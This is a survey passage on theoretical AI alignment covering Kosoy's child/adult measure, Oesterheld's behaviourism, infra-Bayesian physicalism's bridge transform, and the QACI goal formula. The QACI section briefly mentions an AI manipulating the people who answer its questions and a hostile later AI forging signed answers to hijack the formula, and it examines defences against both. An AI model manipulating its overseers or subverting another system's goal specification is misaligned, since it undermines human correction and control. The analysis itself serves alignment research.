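The second measure has another weakness, which Kosoy illustrated with imaginary creatures called Snarks. A Snark produces an enormous amount of utility when it sees a robot whose machine code is "000000…", but it eats any other robot it sees, causing an equally enormous loss. One can choose a universal machine that gives a world full of Snarks a high prior weight. The measure can then rank "000000…" as the most intelligent code, although it computes nothing of interest.

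AIXI does not have this problem, because its environment receives only its actions. In a physical world, code is also an object that others can see, and it uses energy and gives off heat, like the agents in Soares's Heating Up game. A measure of what happens if the machine contains q includes all these side effects. Some of them should count, but here they mean that the prior determines the winner before the agent can learn anything.

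Kosoy's repair divides the hardware into two machines. The *child* receives the same inputs as the adult but has no outputs of its own. It can only write to a template memory. At a moment that the operators choose, the template becomes the program of the *adult*, which can act on the world. The new measure rates programs for the child, and the condition inside E_L becomes

Q(X, t(X)) = Q*(X; q),

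where t(X) is now the end of childhood, Q(X, t(X)) is the template at that time, and Q*(X; q) is the template that q would have produced from the same inputs.

This condition applies only to what the child writes, not to the child's own program. Two child programs that write the same template get the same score, even if one is "000000…" and the other is a million bits long. A child that has seen evidence of Snarks may still write "000000…" as the adult's program, and would be right to do so in a world full of Snarks. Kosoy hoped for a theorem showing that the new score depends only weakly on the universal machine, but did not have one. The same bias reappears if the agent starts with limited knowledge of mathematics. Kosoy proposed an earlier stage, the "fetus", which receives no inputs and learns only mathematics.

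### Comparing behaviour

Kosoy's child matters only through what it writes. The philosophical version of this idea is behaviourism, which Caspar Oesterheld considered applying to the whole problem in *Naturalized induction* (2017). Under this proposal, a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. Dai's agent likewise cares only about what a subroutine returns.

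Oesterheld used two decision problems to show why an agent needs a rule of this kind. In the first, two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility and agent 2's destroys 50. You know that agent 1 is you. If agent 2 is also you, you should not push, because the total would be −49. If agent 2 is not you, causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends pushing. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, still recommends not pushing if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

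In the second problem, the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. If both agents count as you and the worlds are equally likely, pushing has an expected value of 0.5 − 25 = −24.5. If only the agent in world 1 counts as you, your own existence rules out world 2, and pushing is worth 1. What both decision theories recommend now depends on whether the agent in world 2 runs your program.

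Comparing behaviour is reasonable for choices like these, because what matters is which buttons move together. Oesterheld at first objected that the rule ignores experience. Merge sort and insertion sort put every list in the same order, but by different steps. Given 3, 1, 2, insertion sort first moves the 1 to get 1, 3, 2, and then moves the 2. Merge sort can sort the last two numbers, which are already in order, and then merge them with the 3, so the list 1, 3, 2 never occurs. If the two processes had experiences, those experiences would presumably differ. Oesterheld also noted that no single number captures how two variables depend on each other, so it is unclear what "to the extent" means. One could require perfect correlation instead.

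About a month later, Oesterheld returned to the idea in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), which Johannes Treutlein shared on the AI Alignment Forum. Any proposal of this kind gives up the distinction that led to the trace test. It also still needs a decoder, because someone has to specify which physical events are the outputs and what they stand for. With an unrestricted decoder, Chalmers's notebook behaves exactly like the two-bit agent.

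Lookup tables are the simplest example of right behaviour without the right steps. The sixteen-entry table of the two-bit agent's final states takes only 32 bits to store, probably less than the agent's program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes precise the common intuition that this advantage disappears as the table grows. With enough entries, even the most efficiently encoded table needs a longer program than one that computes the function. For 30 inputs, the table of final states would have over a billion entries. A small device that gives the right answer for every entry is almost certainly computing the answers, but it may do so by different steps from the agent's, just as the two sorting methods produce the same result by different steps.

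Oesterheld also described a way to avoid searching for the agent by adding an imaginary copy of it, outside physics, to every possible world. The agent reasons as if it were certainly this copy, which affects the real world only through correlations, much as Kosoy's ideal run does. But the agent can then no longer learn anything from the fact that it exists. In the problem with two worlds, it never pushes the button, even if world 2 obviously contains no physical copy of it. Oesterheld suspected that there is no objective fact about which processes implement which algorithms. When a commenter replied that there would then be no objectively correct decision theory either, Oesterheld largely agreed.

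### Asking what physics depends on

Kosoy and Alexander Appel made the idea of logical dependence much more exact in infra-Bayesian physicalism. They wanted hypotheses that describe the world without reference to an observer. If a hypothesis has to predict camera images, "when every pixel turns black, everything changes" is a simple rule to add. But the pixels may have turned black only because someone threw a towel over the camera, and a law of physics that made everything change when that happened would be very contrived.

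Their answer starts with a list of programs. An *assignment*, y, gives an output for every program on the list. Only one assignment is correct, but a reasoner with limited knowledge of mathematics has to consider others. A hypothesis, Θ, connects assignments to physical states, x. Roughly, a program runs if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different.

To express this, Kosoy and Appel add a third item, α, the set of assignments that the physical state leaves open. If α contains only assignments in which program P outputs 1, then the physical state settles P's output, and P's output is *manifest*. The *bridge transform* of Θ is the set of all probability distributions over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

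1. The assignment y always belongs to α.
2. Take any rule that replaces assignments with other assignments. Apply it to y, discard the cases in which the new assignment is outside α, and then ignore α. The remaining probabilities must be compatible with Θ.

The second condition requires that the physical state still make sense after any change to programs' outputs that α leaves open. If changing P's output would contradict what Θ implies about physics, α cannot leave that output open.

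### Two programs and a lamp

Suppose two programs, P and Q, each output one bit. We write an assignment as two digits, with P's output first. The physical world is a single lamp, and according to Θ it is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0. Θ contains no information about which outputs are correct. Now let P output 1 and Q output 0, so the assignment is 10 and the lamp is on.

| α | Manifest outputs | Allowed? |
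|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both | Yes |
| 10, 11 | P's only | Yes |
| 00, 10 | Q's only | No |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Neither | No |

The third row fails because one could replace 10 with 00, which is also in α. The lamp would then be on although P outputs 0, and Θ rules that out. The fourth row fails for the same reason. P's output is manifest in both allowed rows, so this world definitely runs P.

Q's output may or may not be manifest. The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it is not. Kosoy and Appel defend this limit by pointing out that a closer look at the world may reveal small details that depend on further programs. A more detailed hypothesis should narrow the possibilities without contradicting what a coarser one implied.

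The definition also covers lamps that depend on both P and Q, and lamps that are noisy. If the lamp is on exactly when P and Q have different outputs, α can be the set {01, 10}. The physical state then determines that the outputs differ, but not what either output is. If the lamp is noisy, the definition gives a probability that P runs. Suppose the lamp comes on 90% of the time if P outputs 1 and 20% of the time if P outputs 0. In either case it is on at least 20% of the time and off at least 10% of the time, so the two distributions overlap by 30%, and P runs with a probability of at least 70%.

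The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because ordinary probabilities don't work here. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and an agent using it prepares for the worst of them. Suppose instead that Θ gives P's outputs a fixed probability of one half each, and that the lamp has nothing to do with P. Let a be the probability that P manifestly outputs 0, b the probability that it manifestly outputs 1, and u the probability that its output is open, so that a + b + u = 1. Replacing every output with 0 discards the cases in b and leaves a + u, which may not exceed one half. Likewise, b + u may not exceed one half. Adding these two limits gives 1 + u ≤ 1, so u must be 0, and the theory counts P as running in a world that has no connection with it. To avoid this, Θ has to leave the probabilities of P's outputs completely open.

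An agent can use the transform to find itself. Let G(h) be the action that the agent's program G chooses after a history h of actions and observations. The agent treats h as a real memory only if the physical state determines what G does after every earlier part of h, and the world would in fact produce those actions. If a copy is created with false memories, they do not count as real, because the earlier choices never took place. For the ordinary case of an agent outside its world, Kosoy and Appel proved that, under suitable assumptions, the manifest histories are exactly those that occur, and every policy gets the same expected loss as in the ordinary theory. The two theories disagree if something in the world simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because under the new theory the agent should expect to experience that situation too.

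### Rocks, lists and lookup tables

The bridge transform needs no decoder and applies no penalty when the evidence of a computation is scattered or scrambled. It still handles the standard counterexamples surprisingly well, although these features might suggest that it would find any computation in any system. Suppose that the list of programs includes the two-bit agent on every series of up to four inputs, and that Θ leaves the outputs open.

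| World | Does its behaviour match? | Does its state depend on the agent's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | No, since it ignores the inputs | No |
| List of inputs | Only if a decoder does the adding | No |
| Table copied from the agent's answers | Yes | Yes, for every entry |
| Table filled in by chance | Yes | No |
| Adding circuit | Yes | Yes, if Θ connects its gates with the agent |

The rock would be in the same states if 1 and 1 added up to 3. The list of inputs, which was the hard case for every limit on the decoder's length, would also be the same. No decoder can change that, because the list contains nothing about what the agent's program does with the inputs.

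The table is a harder case because it can pass if someone ran the agent to fill it in. Each entry would then have been different if the agent's output had been different, and the physical state settles all the outputs in the table, including those that nobody ever looks up. The requirement about earlier parts of a history can exclude a table that covers only complete series of four inputs, but not one that also covers the shorter series. A printed copy of the agent's trace also passes because its contents depend on the agent's outputs, as would Chalmers's videotape. A table that has the same entries by chance fails because it does not depend on the agent. The result therefore depends on how an object came about, and a record of a computation counts as much as the computation itself. That may be right for an agent deciding what its choices affect, but it is a poor guide to whether a mind is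 at work in the table now.

Encryption gives a milder version of the same pattern. Suppose a coin decides whether a lamp shows P's output or the opposite. The coin and the lamp together determine P's output, so P runs if the physical state includes both. If the state includes only the lamp, nothing shows that P runs, because the lamp is on half the time whatever P does. An encrypted agent therefore passes as long as the physical state includes the key, or the history in which someone made the key, however hard the key is to find.

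A world program has only one run, which doesn't determine what the circuit's cells would have been if the agent's program had returned something else. That dependence has to come from Θ, so the circuit's row contains a condition. A hypothesis might treat each gate's output as the output of a small program and record how the agent's outputs follow from those of the gates. Kosoy and Appel prove that one can leave out programs whose outputs follow from others in this way and add them again later, so the agent runs wherever the gates do. But a hypothesis could instead compute the cells directly from the laws of the grid and leave the agent's outputs open. The circuit would then count as running the agent no more than the rock does. Which hypotheses an agent should start with is an open problem in the theory.

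Knowing too much causes the opposite error. If Θ already implies that 1, 1, 0 and 1 add up to 3, this fact is manifest in every physical state, so the rock counts as running the agent on those inputs. Kosoy has said that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. Whether a rock runs a program would then depend on how much arithmetic the person asking has done. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be less subjective than it looks. An agent that has learned a fact is part of the world, so the fact is manifest in the world's state, and other rational agents who know this should agree. They had no theorem showing this, and agreement about what someone knows would still not make the rock compute anything.

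### The monotonicity principle

Because no computation can be ruled out, the theory restricts what an agent can want. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to any world that runs a certain painful computation and 0 to every other world. The painful computation might be running in any world, and the agent judges each world by the worst case, so every world gets a loss of 10 and the preference has no effect. The theory allows only preferences that satisfy the *monotonicity principle*, under which making more computational facts manifest, with the outputs unchanged, never increases the loss.

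Kosoy's simplest example is an agent that can have two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both),

and likewise for green. The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but having neither experience must be at least as bad as anything else, and having both at least as good. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst outcome, and extra copies can never do harm. In one version that Kosoy and Appel propose, only the copy that is best off counts, so two copies with losses of 3 and 7 give a total loss of 3. For an agent that cares about the whole world, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of misery is never bad.

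Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so this is a serious objection, and Kosoy has called it the strongest one to the theory. Kosoy and Appel offered several replies. They found it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no reason to make us so, and that we need a separate theory of agents who think of their own minds as special. Another reply is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some probability to continuing in another form, death can rank above the worst outcome, and a preference for death over suffering reflects a belief about what follows death. A third reply is to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

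Kosoy and Appel also considered that the formalism might be wrong. An easy fix is to assume that a computation isn't running unless the physical state shows that it is, which would allow an agent to hope that a painful computation is absent. But then a more detailed description of the same world could reverse conclusions drawn from a coarser one, and they expected this to interfere with learning. The first reply seems weak as a defence of the definition, because it makes sense to ask whether a computation is absent from a world, whatever humans evolved to believe, and a theory that can never imply absence leaves half of the original question open.

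Kosoy and Appel thought the practical damage might be small for an AI that learns its goals from a user. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the end of everything and something worse, but a great deal would already have gone wrong by then. It might also choose wrongly when serving several users, by creating a separate world for each and ignoring that one user's world contains things another considers atrocities.

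About a year after publication, Kosoy reported no new problems with the framework but little progress on the old ones, and wrote that every known way to avoid the monotonicity principle required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. Kosoy has since become more optimistic, writing in added notes that there do seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle. The original theory also assumes a probability distribution over physical states, whereas quantum mechanics describes a system by a density matrix, which gives probabilities only for a chosen measurement. Kosoy reports a solution to this gap in the same notes.

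A reader asked why the theory needs physical states, since the agent's loss depends only on y and α. Kosoy replied that the theory might do without them by starting with hypotheses directly about y and α, as long as the bridge transform leaves those hypotheses unchanged. The world would then consist entirely of facts about computations and about which of those facts are manifest, so there would be no run in which to look for an agent.

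## Locating an AI and its data in world hypotheses: the QACI proposal, 2022 to 2023

Kosoy and Appel's agent looks for programs in the world. Tamsin Leake, of the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, also wanted to search the whole universe from the outside, but for a more concrete target, a computer file. In Leake's proposal, QACI (*question-answer counterfactual interval*), a person generates a large random file, the "question", and reads it. If the file contained a real question instead of noise, the person would work on it for about a week and store a second file, the "answer". The AI's goal is a formula for what the person would have answered if the file had contained a certain question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The AI then outputs the action it expects to score highest.

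The formula has to find the file by its contents, among all the universes that a program could compute. It cannot give the file's coordinates, because nobody knows our universe's program or how its states represent a hard drive.

Leake and Persson gave the full definition in 2023 in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their world hypotheses are starting tapes for a universal quantum Turing machine. A tape that reads as the binary number N has weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)², so each extra bit divides the weight by about four. Within a run, weight also falls with the square of the number of steps. Step 1,000,000 gets about 10^−12 of the weight of the start, whereas halving the weight at every step would leave 2^−1,000,000. In a companion dialogue, Leake cites Aaronson's essay on complexity to argue that only exponentially unlikely states should count as not existing. Leake justifies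 the square itself only as a simple choice that works.

### Reading data out and writing it back

To find an n-bit string b, the formula considers pairs of programs. A decoder, D, splits a state of the world, s, into n bits of data and a remainder, z. A writing rule, E, combines data and a remainder into a state of the world. The pair must satisfy

D(s) = (b, z)

D(E(b′, z)) = (b′, z) for every n-bit string b′.

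A *location* is the function that sends each b′ to E(b′, z), the counterfactual world in which the file contains b′. Because the decoder has to read back every b′, it can't simply print b whatever the world is like. But these equations would still allow a writing rule that built a completely different world around b′. Leake and Persson therefore also consider how much history the counterfactual world shares with the actual one. For a given D, E and s, the weight is

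K⁻(D, E) × δ(s) × average over b′ of [S(s, E(b′, z)) / (t_D + t_E)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K⁻(D, E) | The simplicity of the two programs taken together |
| δ(s) | The weight of state s in the part of the run under search, intended to be higher for earlier states |
| S | How much past the actual and counterfactual states share |
| t_D, t_E | The steps that reading and writing take |

Leake and Persson suggest a version of K⁻ in which a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of about 2^−2ℓ, the square of its weight in the universal prior. Information that D and E have in common counts only once. The searches for different files can also share a hint, such as a description of how to read a particular laptop's memory out of the laws of physics, so that each search needs to add only a date and a range of memory. The remainder z is not counted, however large it is.

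### Three bits in a row of eight cells

Suppose a world is a row of eight cells. Five have fixed colours, and at tick 10 three coin flips set cells 3 to 5. The row is now 01101001, and we are looking for the string 101. The intended decoder reads cells 3 to 5 and returns 101 with the remainder 01001. A rival decoder also returns 101, by reading cells 1 to 3, which contain 011, and flipping the first two bits.

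| New data | Row from the intended rule | Can it occur? | Row from the rival rule | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 01101001 | Yes | 01101001 | Yes |
| 100 | 01100001 | Yes | 01001001 | Yes |
| 010 | 01010001 | Yes | 10001001 | No |
| 111 | 01111001 | Yes | 00101001 | No |

Both decoders read back whatever their writing rules put in. All eight possible strings give a row that can occur under the intended rule, but only two do under the rival rule, because the other six change cells that the coins never touch. If all the possible rows share the same amount of history, the rival scores a quarter as much on this part. Specifying which bits to flip adds about three bits to the rival's program, which divides its weight by another 64. With equal running times, the rival's weight is therefore about 1/256 of the intended location's.

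For a string of n bits, such a correction takes about n bits to specify and divides the weight by about 2^2n. Leake therefore wants the file to be several gigabytes long. The shared hint must not contain the file, because a decoder could then copy the correction from the hint using very few extra bits.

The example needs the coins because the altered rows would never occur in a deterministic world. They would then share no history with the actual row under Leake and Persson's definition, and only the unaltered string would contribute to the score. This leaves open Soares's question about what a deterministic world would have done under different circumstances. Quantum branching avoids the problem if the question comes from a quantum random number generator, because other branches then actually contain other questions.

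### Putting the question before the AI

The answer should come from someone who lived before the AI started, because the AI could manipulate anyone who answered later. The formula searches for two large files instead of the AI's computation. The first, μ₁, is from before the question, and the second, μ₂, is from after the question but before the AI's launch. Leake and Persson suggest including the AI's code, an explanation of QACI, large parts of the internet and a copy of a language model.

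The formula looks for μ₁ in the future of the starting tape, and for the question and μ₂ in the future of μ₁. It accepts them only if

F(question, μ₂) > F(μ₂, question),

where F(x, y) measures how far the state containing y lies in the future of the state containing x. Leake calls this condition a bit hacky. Finally, the formula puts a new question into the file and looks for an answer in the future of the altered world. No condition places the answer before μ₂, so that part of the order depends on a preference for early matches.

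Leake and Persson's sketch of F captures only order in time, which is weaker than causal order. F(x, y) is positive if the starting tape leads to x after some number of steps and to y after at least as many, whether or not x leads to y. An event in one quantum branch can therefore count as the future of an event in another. Leake has elsewhere rejected order in time as a guide to causation.

### Data instead of a trace

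A file is much easier to specify than an execution trace. It can be located in a single state of the world, so there is no need to decide how to match up steps or how finely to divide them. A random file also has no short description that would let a decoder produce it without reading the world, whereas many traces do. *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* makes a related comparison between QACI and maximising diamonds. An AI that maximises diamonds needs a definition of "diamond" that still works when its understanding of physics changes, while QACI only has to point to data with a causal link to a human.

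As with Hutter's rule, finding the AI's code inside μ₁ does not establish that any machine is running it. Leake and Persson considered also locating the AI's action, or its code as it runs over time, but were not convinced that this would prevent the failures that worried them.

QACI needs computation between the question and the answer, since the altered state has to evolve under the laws of the world until someone stores a reply. But the formula checks only the reply. An impostor's reply would count the same as the intended person's if it had the right form and was easy enough to find.

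### Accidental and deliberate false matches

Some false matches are accidents, which Leake calls "Boltzmann blobs" after Boltzmann brains. Leake hopes that their effects are random and mostly cancel out when the formula averages over all locations. An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, expressed less confidence, warning that decoders might return so much garbage in counterfactual worlds that the intended signal would disappear, and that the choice of Turing machine encoding might dominate the result. One suggested remedy was to have the person compare two actions instead of rating one. The formula would present each pair in both orders, so that a consistent preference would stand out from noise.

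Deliberate false matches are more dangerous than accidental ones. A later AI with other goals could fill its part of the universe with easily found "answers" that favour those goals, and the AI running QACI might then act on them. Distant aliens could do the same. Leake and Persson's main defences are a signature on each answer and the preference for early matches.

The signature is a very long hash of the answer and the question together. Without it, the formula would pick whatever strings are easiest to find, such as long rows of zeros. It also ties each answer to one question, which makes up for some of the weakness of F. The hash must take too long for the intended decoder to compute. Otherwise a decoder could read any text that lies beside blank memory, compute its hash and combine the hash with the zeros, making the text appear validly signed. Such a decoder can be reversible, so it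 passes the read-back test. Slowness gives only weak protection, though, because running time only divides the weight. A hash that takes 2^80 steps lowers a decoder's weight about as much as 40 extra bits of program would.

The AI running QACI must also be unable to compute the hash, although the person's computer must be able to. Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and confining the AI to a classical one. A later AI with its own quantum computer could still sign false answers.

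The preference for early matches is meant to deal with that AI. For each pair D and E, the formula keeps only the states with the highest δ, which should be the earliest ones in which the pair works. If the person's answer and a later forgery are readable in the same way, the formula keeps the person's answer. But the rule applies to each pair separately, so a forger can store false answers in a format that the intended decoder can't read. The formula then weighs those answers against the person's by simplicity instead of time.

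Under the squared weights, making many similar forgeries lowers their combined weight. Picking out one of N copies takes about log₂ N bits, so each copy gets about 1/N² and all of them together get about 1/N. Under UDASSA's weights, the total would stay the same for any N. A forger would do better to make one copy that is easier to describe than a laptop on Earth.

Leake was also unsure whether aliens could use quantum branching to forge any possible file. There is reason to worry, because if the question consists of n random bits, the person's generator and an alien's each produce it with probability 2^−n. In a universe that contains every branch, both events happen, and making the file longer makes both rarer by the same factor. The counting bound does not help, because it assumes that the run is independent of the string, while this run contains every string of that length. Requiring the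 question to come after μ₁ helps only if μ₁ is harder for aliens to reproduce than it was for our history to produce.

Leake proposed several approaches to this problem. One was to link the question's world more closely to the AI's action. Another was to replace μ₁ and μ₂ with something like a map of the whole internet that the AI could consult as needed, although this raises its own security problems. As a last defence, the formula could combine the scores from different locations using a bargaining rule called Rose, which should make it harder for hostile locations to gain influence through threats. None of these ideas comes with a proof that the intended location would win.

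### Worlds too coarse to contain the file

The decoder has to return b exactly, so a hypothesis that describes a room only by its temperature and furniture contributes nothing. The file exists only in a world detailed enough to include the charges on a memory chip. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that no AI could compute such a world from its start, because small differences grow too quickly in chaotic systems and simplified models blur the details that matter. The post recommends definitions that work on a patch of space and time with conditions at its edges, so the search can start in the middle of history.

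A defender of QACI replied that the AI needs only to make good guesses about the formula's value, just as someone can guess, without a brain scan, that a French neighbour was more likely to be thinking about French things than Korean ones. The defender added that a future quantum computer might simulate our whole past, because the region we can influence is much larger than the region that influenced us. The critic accepted that the definition still works, but denied that anyone could recover details such as the air temperature, to five decimal places, at a chosen spot when the apple hit Newton.

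The reply about guessing defends the definition well, since the definition can refer to a detailed world that nobody computes. But it leaves open how an AI that reasons with coarse models should estimate the weights of locations that exist only in detailed models, and the danger from forgers depends on those weights.

*The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI on similar grounds, arguing that a formula can point to human values even if no one can calculate it. Commenters asked whose values the formula would point to, and what would stop the AI from making a catastrophic mistake before it understood them. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that such an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked, which would rule out starting with a weak system and gradually making it more capable.

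*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists QACI as an active research agenda with one to ten full-time staff and $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The only 2024 output it lists, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, moves away from searching over programs. That work suggests that hostile programs might dominate any prior made of programs, even with many added constraints, and looks for a prior that is not fundamentally computational.
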